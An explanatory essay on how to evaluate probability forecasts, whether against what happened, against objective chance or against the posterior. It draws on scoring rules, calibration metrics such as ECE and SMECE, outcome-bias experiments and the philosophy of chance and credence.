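# Judging probability forecasts by the right probability or by what happened

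## Outcomes, chances and posteriors: the terms and one example

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event, such as rain tomorrow or a change of government. The standard methods for checking these numbers afterwards come from meteorology, and economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have since adopted them. In every field, a single outcome does not settle whether the forecaster made a mistake. If a forecaster says that the chance of rain is 70% and the day stays dry, the forecast was wrong in the sense that it said rain was more likely. But it also gave a 30% chance of a dry day, and if the forecaster is any good, about three in ten of the days with this forecast should be dry.

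Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, gives a medical example of the same kind. A radiologist studies a scan and is 70% confident that the growth is malignant. A biopsy later shows whether it is. Leznik separates the question of what the biopsy found from the question of whether 70% was the right amount of confidence, given the scan. Both questions are about how the radiologist's number compares with something else, which we can call the *target* of the comparison. There are three possible targets.

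### Three targets

The *realisation* is what happened in the single case. It takes the value 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not.

The *chance* of an event is its objective probability, if it has one, regardless of what anyone knows. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, used coins and radioactive atoms as his standard cases. An atom has a certain chance of decaying within the year, and it would have that chance even if nobody held any belief about it and no other atom like it existed. Chances change with time. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at eleven o'clock and tosses a coin at every fork to choose a turn. The chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42% at the start, falls to 26% after half an hour of bad turns, rises to 78% by 11:45, and is 100% from 11:49, when the walker arrives. So anyone who compares a forecast with "the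 chance" needs to specify the time at which the chance is measured.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness*, an event that has already happened has a chance of 1. The growth is already malignant or benign when the radiologist looks at the scan, so its chance of being malignant is 1 or 0. Her 70% can therefore only be a measure of the uncertainty left after she sees the scan, not an estimate of an intermediate chance.

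The *posterior* (in full, the posterior predictive probability) is the probability of the event given the forecaster's *information set*, which is everything the forecaster may use when making the forecast. In *The role of the information set for forecasting*, Holzmann and Eulert (2014) formally define an information set as a collection of events, roughly those the forecaster can know to be true or false. The ideal forecast is then the conditional distribution of the outcome given that collection. An event therefore has one posterior for each information set. A doctor who has seen only the scan and a doctor who has also read the family history can give different numbers, and each number can be the correct posterior given what that doctor has seen.

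A *credence* is an actual person's degree of belief, and it differs from all of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists three main concepts of probability: the support that evidence gives to a claim, a person's degree of confidence in it, and a physical probability in the world. Posteriors fall under evidential support, credences under confidence and chances under physical probability. The realisation is a fact rather than a probability, so it is not on the list.

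### A box of coins

All three targets are easy to compute in the following example. A box holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin that look alike. One kind has a 0.8 chance of landing heads, and the other has a 0.2 chance. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it once and gets heads. A forecaster who knows all this must then give a probability that the same coin lands heads on its next toss.

The first step is to work out which kind of coin it probably is. Before the toss each kind had probability 0.5. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the head changes this to

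P(0.8 coin | heads) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

The figure 0.8 now has two jobs, which is a possible source of confusion. It is the chance of heads for one kind of coin, and it is also the probability that the coin in hand is of that kind. The two agree only because the box holds the kinds in equal numbers and their chances add up to 1. Bayesians would call the second figure a posterior as well, but the forecast is about the next toss and not about the kind of coin, so one more step is necessary. Weight each chance by the probability of the coin that has it:

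P(heads next | heads) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

Lewis does the same calculation for a single coin that may not be fair. He imagines a person who is 27% confident that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80%. That person should be 62% confident that the coin will fall heads. This 62% is not the chance of heads under any of the three hypotheses, just as no coin in the box has a 0.68 chance of heads.

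For the next toss, the realisation is 0 or 1, the chance is 0.2 or 0.8, and the posterior is 0.68. If the coin's chance of heads is 0.2 and the toss lands tails, a forecast of 0.68 matches the posterior exactly but misses the chance by 0.48 and the realisation by 0.68.

The posterior depends on what the forecaster knows. If the first toss had landed tails, the same calculation would give 0.32. A forecaster who did not see the first toss should say 0.5, and one who could read a secret mark on the coin should say 0.8 or 0.2, in which case the posterior equals the chance. The posterior also depends on the mix of coins in the box, so a forecaster who was wrong about the mix would get a different number.

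Judging a forecast is harder when the forecaster could have known more than they did. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *AlphaBet*, where they trained a language model to search a dated archive of news and forecast events from what it found. They distinguish between the probability that the whole archive supports on a given date, the probability that the retrieved evidence supports, and the probability that the model reports. In the coin example, if a slip of paper beside the box records the first head, and the forecaster leaves it unread and says 0.6, then the available record supports 0.68, the forecaster's own knowledge supports 0.5, and the report is 0.6. Ye and colleagues would call the difference between 0.68 and 0.5 an information gap and the difference between 0.5 and 0.6 a reporting gap. The two errors partly cancel here, since the reported 0.6 is closer to 0.68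 than 0.5 is.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast f and a realisation y into a penalty. The best known is the *Brier score*, the squared difference (f − y)² averaged over all the forecasts under review. The forecaster who said 70% before the dry day gets a penalty of 0.7² = 0.49, and would have got 0.3² = 0.09 if it had rained.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted to grade forecasters without tempting them to announce something other than what they believed. His version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and was exactly twice the modern figure for a yes-or-no event. He illustrated it with ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, while saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

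The *logarithmic score* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the 70% forecast receives a penalty of −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if it rains and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it does not. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most at the extremes. If a forecaster gives an event probability 0 and it happens, the Brier penalty is 1 but the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

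Here are both scores for four possible forecasts of the next toss in the coin example. The "average" columns give the expected penalty for a forecaster who has seen one head, when heads has probability 0.68.

| Forecast of heads | Brier, heads | Brier, tails | Brier, average | Log, heads | Log, tails | Log, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
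| 0.68 | 0.102 | 0.462 | 0.218 | 0.386 | 1.139 | 0.627 |
| 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.640 | 0.232 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.320 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

If the toss lands heads, the forecast of 1 gets the best score and 0.68 comes third. On average, though, 0.68 does best on both measures, because both are strictly proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is *proper* if its expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports the probability from which the outcome is drawn, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the first clear statement of the idea to McCarthy in 1956.

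For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let the event have probability p and let the forecaster report r. The expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

Its derivative with respect to r is 2(r − p), which is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above p, so the minimum is at r = p.

Some plausible penalties fail this test, such as the absolute difference between forecast and realisation. With p = 0.68, an honest report of 0.68 has an expected penalty of 0.68 × 0.32 + 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.435, while a report of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.32. Under this rule, a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by reporting 1 whenever the probability is above one half.

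The definition of properness leaves open what counts as "the probability from which the outcome is drawn". For repeated tosses of one 0.8 coin, it is 0.8, which is also the best constant forecast. Across all cases in which someone draws a fresh coin and the first toss lands heads, it is 0.68, which is also the best forecast for someone who cannot tell the coins apart. Holzmann and Eulert prove more generally that, among all forecasts that use only a given information set, the conditional distribution given that set has the lowest expected score under any strictly proper rule. They also prove that a larger information set never worsens the expected score of the ideal forecast. In the coin example, the expected Brier score is 0.25 for someone who has seen nothing, 0.218 for someone who has seen the first toss, and 0.16 for someone who knows which kind of coin it is.

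### Calibration

A score is computed for each forecast and then averaged, whereas *calibration* is a property of a whole series. A series is calibrated if, among the cases given forecast q, the event occurs in a share q. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) describes a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, only 20% of which turn out wet. Someone who relies on this forecaster might do best to read "30%" as 20%.

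If we draw a coin from the box 1,000 times, toss it twice each time, and get exactly the expected counts, we draw each kind of coin 500 times. The 0.8 coins give 400 heads on the first toss, and 320 of these are followed by a second head. The 0.2 coins give 100 heads on the first toss, and 20 of these are followed by a second head. So of the 500 cases that began with heads, 340 continue with heads, a share of 0.68. Of the 500 that began with tails, 160 continue with heads, a share of 0.32. A forecaster who says 0.68 after heads and 0.32 after tails is therefore calibrated.

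A *reliability diagram* plots the same comparison, with forecasts on the horizontal axis, the share of events that occurred on the vertical axis, and one point for each group of similar forecasts. For a calibrated forecaster, the points lie on the diagonal. In the coin example they are (0.68, 0.68) and (0.32, 0.32). A second forecaster who exaggerates, saying 0.8 after heads and 0.2 after tails, has points at (0.8, 0.68) and (0.2, 0.32). The first is below the diagonal and the second above it, which is the usual pattern of overconfidence. Brier's 1950 table of 85 rain forecasts contains the numbers for such a diagram. The forecast classes covered the scale from 0 to 1, but the observed shares of rain ran only from 0.07 to 0.50, and he concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

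The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. Sort the forecasts into bins of similar values. If bin k holds nₖ of the n forecasts, with a mean forecast fₖ and a share oₖ of events that occurred, then

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |fₖ − oₖ|.

*V-ECE* (2026) credits the measure to Naeini and colleagues (2015) and Guo and colleagues (2017). It is 0 for the calibrated forecaster and 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.68| + 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.32| = 0.12 for the exaggerating one.

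Bins are necessary because forecasters seldom repeat exactly the same number, as *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) points out for forecasts on prediction markets. But the choice of bins is arbitrary, and *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) warns that the ECE depends heavily on it. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives the same warning about reliability diagrams. In the extreme case, if all 1,000 of the exaggerating forecaster's forecasts go into a single bin, the mean forecast and the share of heads are both 0.5, and the ECE falls from 0.12 to 0.

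A forecaster can also be calibrated while knowing very little. In this example, someone who ignores the first toss and says 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but has a worse Brier score (0.25) than the exaggerating forecaster (0.232). The Brier score reflects both failings because it splits into a calibration part and a part for how well the forecasts sort the cases, as Foster and Hart (2025) recall in *Proper Calibeating*.

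### Three positions

People who judge by the posterior call a forecast right when it equals the probability that the forecaster's information supported, whatever happens afterwards. People who judge by chance think a credence is better the closer it is to the event's objective chance, whether or not anyone could have known that chance. People who judge by outcomes think only the forecasts issued and what happened should count. This view is close to the "weak prequential principle" in Dawid and Vovk's *Prequential probability*, under which a test of a forecaster's performance may take account of the forecaster's strategy only through the forecasts actually issued.

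They disagree about whether a one-off event such as an election has an objective chance and, if it does, whether a forecaster should be judged against that chance when the evidence did not reveal it. They also disagree about who should compute the posterior when, unlike in the box of coins, nobody has stated the starting probabilities or listed the evidence, and about whether the calculation should include evidence that was available but unread. Finally, they disagree about whether a standard must be something that people can observe, even if bad luck will then sometimes make a good forecaster look bad on a short record.

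## The case for judging a forecast by the posterior

A forecaster has to give a probability before the event, using the information available at the time. If they give the probability that this information supports, nobody in their position could have expected to do better, whatever happens next. People who judge by the posterior therefore conclude that forecasters should get neither credit nor blame for luck in the outcome.

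Decision analysts have long judged decisions this way. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, argue that information that arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality, because the decision maker could not have used it. They quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who described a decision as a bet whose quality depends on the stakes and the odds. A forecast is simpler than a decision because the forecaster has no stakes to weigh and only has to get the odds right.

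Baron and Hershey accept that a judge who does not know what the decision maker knew can reasonably treat the outcome as a clue to it. This is why a space-shuttle accident leads people to suspect bad decisions. Outcomes can also teach people about similar cases. Someone who draws cards from a deck of unknown composition learns something about the deck, but would learn nothing by drawing from an ordinary deck and replacing the card each time. The box of coins is like the ordinary deck. The judge knows the mix of coins and that the forecaster saw one head, so if the next toss lands tails after a forecast of 0.68, the judge has no reason to think worse of the forecast.

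### Outcome bias

Most people do not judge this way. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead, and the operation succeeds in one version and kills the man in another. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information both times. The average gap was 0.70 over seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings were also higher after good outcomes.

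The students may have suspected that the physician knew something the story left out. Another experiment rules this out by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man gives up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision at 7.5 on average when he won and at −6.5 when he lost.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass story with 692 people online. Each person read only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The gap also appeared among the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count, whose averages were 1.71 and 0.96. Those 44 were a small minority, and the average answer to whether the outcome should count was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The students of 1988 mostly accepted that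 outcomes should not count but failed to follow that principle, whereas most people in the larger study seem to reject it.

The experiments show how people judge, but they cannot show that judging this way is a mistake. Whether it is a mistake depends on the principle about information, which Baron and Hershey argue for separately. In *Judgment by Outcomes*, Lipshitz (1995) reports that Hershey and Baron had criticised other work for failing to show that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz replied that psychologists can study the habit without settling whether it is a bias.

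### Leznik's argument

Leznik applies the principle to machine-learning models, starting from the radiologist's 70% estimate. Suppose a hospital trains a model to assist her that takes a scan x and returns a probability of malignancy f(x). Let p*(x) be the probability of malignancy that a rational person should hold after seeing the scan, given everything already known about how scans relate to diagnoses. If p*(x) and f(x) are both 0.70, the model has represented the uncertainty correctly, whatever the biopsy shows.

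Labels are the answers that researchers attach to cases to train and test a model. A label can be binary, recording whether an event such as a positive biopsy occurred, or probabilistic, recording how likely the event is, as the radiologist's 70% does. Leznik argues that when the label is a probability, testing the model against a 0 or a 1 is a category error, because the test replaces the probability with a different kind of thing. Leznik considers the ECE an example of this error because it compares the mean forecast in each bin with the share of cases in which the event occurred.

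Leznik's alternative is the Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error, or *SMECE*, which changes one term of the formula. If pₖ is the mean of the target probabilities p*(x) for the cases in bin k, and the other symbols are those of the ECE, then

SMECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |fₖ − pₖ|.

SMECE replaces the observed share oₖ in the ECE with pₖ. If every label is 0 or 1, pₖ equals oₖ and the two measures are identical. If every forecast equals its target, SMECE is exactly 0, even for a single case.

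In the coin example, suppose that the first toss lands heads in ten cases and the second toss also lands heads in eight of them. The forecaster who says 0.68 each time has an ECE of |0.68 − 0.8| = 0.12, while the one who exaggerates and says 0.8 has an ECE of 0. Their SMECEs are 0 and 0.12, and would be the same however the second tosses landed. Eight or more heads come up in about a third of such sets of ten, and in those sets a judge who used the ECE would prefer the exaggerating forecaster.

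SMECE keeps one weakness of the ECE. A forecaster who ignores the first toss and always says 0.5 still gets a perfect score of 0, because the targets of 0.68 and 0.32 average 0.5, although every forecast misses its target by 0.18. A judge who has the posterior for every case could avoid this by averaging the squared differences (f − p*)² over the cases, which gives 0.032 here. Leznik notes that the Brier score extends to probabilistic labels in this way, but prefers SMECE because its bins show where on the scale the errors lie. However, the average over individual cases fits the argument better, because the principle behind it is about single forecasts.

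Leznik claims that the metric applies whenever the label is a probability, regardless of where that probability came from. The label can be a Bayesian posterior or an expert's stated confidence. It can come from a frequentist mixture, where 70% of the cases with some set of features are positive and the 70% describes a population rather than a degree of belief. It can also come from *knowledge distillation*, in which engineers train a small "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives.

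But the category-error claim is narrower than it sounds. Leznik recommends the ECE for learning whether forecasts match the frequency of events, and grants that the ECE of a model that matches the posterior tends to 0 as sampled outcomes accumulate. The permanent error in Leznik's simulations comes from thresholded labels. Leznik also writes that a probabilistic label has no underlying binary truth. That may hold for a teacher's output on an ambiguous picture, but the radiologist's growth is either malignant or benign. Leznik can still claim that checking a forecast against the biopsy is a different test from checking it against the posterior, and that a judge interested in the forecaster's reasoning should use the posterior.

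### Matching credence to evidence

Philosophers have an older form of the same idea. Hume wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". Alvin Goldman calls this *evidential proportionalism*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*. It holds that a person's credence in a proposition should match the support their total evidence gives it. If support is a probability, the credence should equal the posterior given that evidence.

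The main rival view is *veritism*, which holds that only accuracy makes a credence good. A credence in a true proposition is better the closer it is to 1, and a credence in a false one is better the closer it is to 0, whatever the evidence was. This seems to be a reason to judge a forecast by what happened instead of by the posterior. *Accuracy and Evidence* (Pettigrew 2013) examines how the goals of being accurate and following the evidence could fit together.

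Pettigrew starts from an argument by the philosopher James Joyce that credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain and also 0.6 that it will not. The squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way, so they are sure to be more accurate. Joyce argues that any credences that break the laws of probability have an alternative that is sure to be more accurate. But if people's credences should also match their evidence, greater accuracy may not be enough reason to change them.

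Pettigrew considers four ways to understand the goal of matching the evidence. It could be a side constraint, which rules out some credences before anyone considers accuracy. It could be a second good that people weigh against accuracy, or one that they cannot compare with accuracy. Or it could be a by-product of pursuing accuracy in the right way. Pettigrew accepts the by-product view because the others all create problems for Joyce's argument.

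Pettigrew (2012), in *Roundtable on Coherence*, gives an example based on an objection by Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. Exactly one of three propositions is true, and someone has credence 0.1 in each. The squared errors add up to 0.81 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.83 whichever is true, and credences of one third each would reduce the total to 0.67. But suppose the evidence requires a credence of at most 0.1 in the first proposition. The person could move to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, but if the first proposition is true, the total rises to about 1.22. Every set of credences that is certain to be more accurate than the original gives the first proposition more than 0.1. The person must therefore either ignore the evidence or keep credences that are sure to be less accurate than some alternative.

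Pettigrew replies that nobody who reasons well gets into this position. A person should start with credences that obey the laws of probability and then update them by conditionalization, the Bayesian step that took the forecaster from one observed head to 0.68. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace supported conditionalization by showing that, judged by a person's starting credences, a plan to conditionalize has the highest expected accuracy of all plans. With the coins, a forecaster who cares only about the Brier penalty will therefore plan to give the posterior, which is 0.68 after heads and 0.32 after tails. In *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, Pettigrew (2018) also derives the rule that a person with no evidence should be equally confident in every possibility. This derivation assumes that the person should be extremely cautious and choose the credences whose worst possible inaccuracy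 is smallest.

Meacham, in *Can All-Accuracy Accounts Justify Evidential Norms?*, doubts that accuracy alone can justify these norms. The derivations use different rules of choice. The rule for equal confidence considers only the worst case, while the rule for conditionalization averages over cases. Meacham argues that each rule may be plausible on its own but that they are not plausible together. The rules also refer to the person's evidence, and Meacham argues that they have to, because a rule that ignored evidence could not yield advice that depends on it. If so, the argument for respecting evidence partly assumes that evidence should be respected.

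The dispute matters to forecasters only after the event, since both sides advise reporting the posterior beforehand. If the toss lands tails, an evidentialist finds nothing wrong with a forecast of 0.68. A veritist like Pettigrew agrees that 0.68 was the rational forecast but thinks 0.5 would have been better, because it was closer to the truth. The by-product view therefore supports judging someone's reasoning by the posterior, but doesn't make the posterior the only measure of how good their forecast was.

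Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, rejects even the advice, arguing that rational belief need not be in proportion to the evidence. Part of the argument is that people who kept their beliefs in proportion to the evidence could manipulate what evidence they receive, and so become more confident of pleasant things they can't control. This argument has less force against a forecaster who must give one number from a fixed file of evidence, because the forecaster doesn't choose what to look at.

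### Whose prior?

The mix of coins in the box supplied the starting probability, or prior. For the radiologist, suppose a certain shadow appears on the scans of 70% of malignant growths and 30% of benign ones. If half of all growths are malignant, as Leznik assumes in the simulations, the posterior probability of malignancy for a scan with the shadow is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.70. In a clinic where only one growth in ten is malignant, the posterior is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27) = 0.21. A judge who does not know which prior is right cannot tell whether 0.70 was a good forecast.

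The clinic can look up its own records, but nobody has comparable records for a new kind of war or the first election under a new constitution. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence alone can determine the right probability in such cases. Permissivists think that two people with the same evidence can rationally hold different credences. Roger White has argued against them, and Meacham's *Impermissive Bayesianism* rejects four of his arguments. If permissivists are right, a body of evidence supports a range of posteriors, and a judge can fault only forecasts outside that range.

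Defenders of the posterior can reply that shared evidence brings forecasts based on different priors closer together. Suppose a coin is one of two kinds, landing heads either 80% or 20% of the time. One forecaster thinks both kinds are equally likely, and another gives the 80% kind only a 10% probability. Before any toss, their forecasts of heads are 0.50 and 0.26. After ten tosses with eight heads, the forecasts are 0.800 and 0.799, so the choice of prior hardly matters. But the forecasts converge only because the forecasters agree on how each kind of coin behaves and have seen ten tosses. With little evidence, or no agreement on what the evidence means, the judge has to state a prior and accept that the verdict depends on it.

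### A target that judges rarely see

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, raise the more practical objection that nobody has the true posterior outside simulations. Researchers have only models fitted to data, and a reference posterior used to check a forecaster is "yet another model" that they have decided to trust. Ferrer and Ramos also consider the idea of a true distribution of the data ill-defined. They recommend scoring classifiers on actual outcomes, using the average of a proper scoring rule.

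This is good advice for anyone who has many outcomes, and a defender of the posterior can accept it. The posterior has the lowest expected penalty under a proper scoring rule, so a long series of outcomes is evidence of how close the forecasts came to it. That does not mean a single outcome can grade a single forecast. The posterior can be the right standard even when outcomes are the only practical way to find out who met it, much as guilt is the standard in a criminal trial although the jury sees only evidence of it.

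One-off forecasts are harder to judge this way. Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing decisions that turned out badly from the decision maker's point of view at the time, which for a forecast would mean working out the posterior after the event. But they cite Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments on hindsight bias, in which he told people how a story ended and asked what probability others who did not know the ending would have given it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities that such people actually gave. Anyone who reconstructs a posterior after an election is likely to make the same error and overestimate how strongly the evidence favored the winner. To avoid this, someone who has the evidence but does not know the result would have to work out the posterior, or someone would have to write it down in advance.

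### Agreement with whoever supplied the probability

If someone supplies a target probability, matching it only shows that the forecast agrees with that person, who may be wrong. Suppose the radiologist says 70% for each of 100 scans, and biopsies later find cancer in 40 of the patients. A model that copies her has a SMECE of 0 and an ECE of 0.30, while a model that always forecasts 40% has a SMECE of 0.30 and an ECE of 0. The first model is perfectly calibrated by Leznik's definition, but few patients would choose it over the second, which matches the observed cancer rate.

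Leznik can reply that SMECE was only meant to measure agreement with the label. Engineers want to know this in knowledge distillation, because the student model is trained to imitate the teacher. But the radiologist argument was about the posterior, which is what a rational person should believe given the scan. Her stated 70% is a credence and may not equal the posterior, though Leznik uses the same symbol, p*, for both. The principle that luck should not count supports comparing a forecast with the posterior. It supports comparing a forecast with an expert's opinion only so far as the expert has judged the evidence correctly, which the hospital would have to check by comparing the radiologist's figures with the biopsies.

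## The case for judging a credence by objective chance

Anyone who judges a forecast by the posterior has to choose a prior, and judges with different priors may reach different verdicts. Comparing credences with objective chances would avoid this difficulty, because that standard seems to depend neither on anyone's opinion nor on luck in the outcome.

### The Principal Principle

The main reason for thinking that chance matters to credence is a rule that Lewis named the Principal Principle, because it seemed to him to capture all we know about chance. Roughly, someone who knows the chance of an event should adopt it as their credence. More exactly, let C be a reasonable set of credences to start from before any evidence comes in. Let A be the event, X the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x, and E any other evidence that is "admissible" at t. Then

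C(A | X and E) = x.

Lewis leads up to the rule with questions about a coin to be tossed at noon. If you are sure that the chance of heads is 50%, your credence in heads should be 50%. Now suppose you also know that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, and that duplicates of it land heads about 90% of the time. It would be stubborn to stay sure that the chance is 50%, but anyone who does should still be 50% confident of heads. The earlier tosses are admissible evidence because they bear on the next toss only by bearing on its chance of heads. A reliable witness's report that the coin landed heads is different, because it should make you nearly certain of heads even though the chance just before noon was 50%.

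Lewis doesn't define admissibility, but suggests that facts about history up to time t and facts about how chances depend on history are generally admissible. From this he derives a second version of the principle. The chance of an event at t is the credence that any reasonable person would reach by conditionalizing on the complete history of the world up to t and the complete theory of how chances depend on history. A chance is therefore a posterior given all information except the future, and judging a forecaster by the chance compares them with someone who has that information.

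Under the Principal Principle, someone who knows the chance of an event should use it as their credence, and someone who is unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, as in the coin box. The principle does not imply that a credence is better the closer it is to a chance that nobody knows. That conclusion requires a further claim about what makes a credence good.

### Chance in the place of truth

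In an unpublished manuscript, *A Puzzle about Partial Belief*, the philosopher Alan Hájek proposes that objective chance vindicates a credence as truth vindicates a belief. A belief succeeds if it is true, but a credence of 0.4 that a basketball player will score is neither true nor false. On his view, if the chance of scoring is 0.4, a credence of 0.4 is exactly right, whether or not the player scores.

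Pettigrew (2012), in *Accuracy, Chance, and the Principal Principle*, turned this idea into an argument for Lewis's Principal Principle. Pettigrew measures the inaccuracy of a set of credences by adding up the squared differences between each credence and the chance of the same proposition. Pettigrew proves that for any set of credences that violates the principle, there is another set that obeys it and is closer to the chances, whatever the chances are.

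The basketball example comes from *Chance, Credence and Circles* (Cariani 2016). Diana is about to take a three-point shot. Steph is certain that Diana's chance of making it is 0.4, but has a credence of 0.9 that she will. If Steph is right about the chance, the 0.9 credence has an inaccuracy of (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.25, and a credence of 0.4 would have had an inaccuracy of 0.

The argument is also supposed to work if Steph is wrong about the chance. Suppose the chance can only be 0.4 or 0.9, and we score Steph on two propositions: that the shot goes in, and that its chance is 0.4. His credences in them are 0.9 and 1. The ideal credences are 0.4 and 1 if the chance is 0.4, and 0.9 and 0 if it is 0.9. We can compare Steph with someone whose credences are 0.5 and 0.8.

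| | Steph (0.9 and 1) | Alternative (0.5 and 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance is 0.4 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| Chance is 0.9 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 |

The alternative is closer in both rows. It also obeys the Principal Principle, which requires someone who is 80% confident that the chance is 0.4 and 20% confident that it is 0.9 to have a credence of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50 in the shot. If we plot each pair of credences as a point, the pairs that obey the principle lie on the line between the two ideal pairs. Steph's pair is off the line, and moving it to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both ideal pairs.

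### Joyce's rival standard

Pettigrew adapted his argument from one in Joyce (1998), *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, that judges credences by truth. Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a truth-value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. He borrows a distinction between guesses and estimates from Richard Jeffrey. Someone who guesses how many hits a baseball player will get in ten at-bats is either right or wrong, while someone who estimates the number wants to be close and may sensibly say 3.27, although nobody can get 3.27 hits. Similarly, a credence of 0.4 in Diana's shot cannot be exactly right, but it can be the best estimate available, so the fact that truth-values are only 0 or 1 is no reason to judge credences by something other than truth.

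Joyce requires that the accuracy of credences depend only on how strong they are and which propositions are true, so chances and the quality of the evidence do not count. Joyce agrees that people also want their beliefs to be well justified, but regards this as a separate virtue. Joyce's conditions do not fix a single measure of inaccuracy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two later sets of conditions, both from 2010, that single out the Brier score.

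Joyce also rejects a proposal by Bas van Fraassen that resembles Hájek's but uses frequencies instead of chances. Van Fraassen suggested that calibration has the role for credences that truth has elsewhere. Suppose the first two of four propositions are true. Someone with credence 0.5 in each is perfectly calibrated. Someone with credences 1, 1, 0.1 and 0 is closer to the truth on every one but slightly worse calibrated. A person with credences 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 who learns that exactly two of the four are true could guarantee perfect calibration by ignoring the evidence for the first two and lowering both credences to 0.5. Hájek's proposal escapes this objection because nobody can alter the chances by changing which propositions share a credence.

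Joyce's standard also has a gap. If Diana's shot goes in, Steph's credence of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01, while a credence of 0.4 would have had an error of 0.36. If she misses, the errors are 0.81 and 0.16. Neither credence is closer to the truth in both cases, so an argument based only on guaranteed improvements in accuracy gives no reason to fault Steph's.

### Pettigrew's return to truth

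Despite this gap, Pettigrew (2013), in *A New Epistemic Utility Argument for the Principal Principle*, went back to closeness to truth and judged the resulting argument superior. It became the official argument of Pettigrew's 2016 book, *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*. Cariani reports that Pettigrew went back because, on virtually every theory of chance, the chances in a world are "information-losing summaries of the truths" there. Someone who thinks only accuracy matters has no obvious reason to aim at a summary when they could aim at the truths themselves.

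The description best fits *Humean* theories, on which chances depend entirely on the pattern of events that actually occur. Hicks (2016), in *Making Fit Fit*, explains Lewis's version, in which the true laws and chances are those of the system that best combines simplicity, strength and fit with the facts. Such a system might give coins a 0.5 chance of heads when the actual frequency is 0.4999999, and the 0.5 doesn't specify which tosses landed heads. Hicks thinks people should defer to chances for the same reason they defer to experts, which is that the chances are closer to the truth than their own credences are. On this view, credences still aim at truth, and chance is a very good guide to it.

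Other theories fit the description less well. In *Rationalizing the Principal Principle for Non-Humean Chance*, Khawaja (2022) contrasts Humean accounts with those that treat chances as basic features of the world, such as propensities. A propensity of 0.4 does not summarise any set of events. But someone who believes in propensities still has to explain why a credence about whether the shot goes in should aim at the propensity and not at whether it goes in.

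Humean theories also require a correction to the Principal Principle. Hicks imagines a coin tossed exactly 400 times. If the chance of heads is 0.5, the chance of 400 heads is about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹. But if every toss landed heads, the best system would not give heads a chance of 0.5. So someone who is sure that the chance is 0.5 should have credence 0 in 400 heads, not the tiny positive credence that the Principal Principle requires. The usual correction, the New Principle, sets credence equal to the chance of the event *given that this theory of chance is correct*. The two principles differ negligibly for ordinary forecasts.

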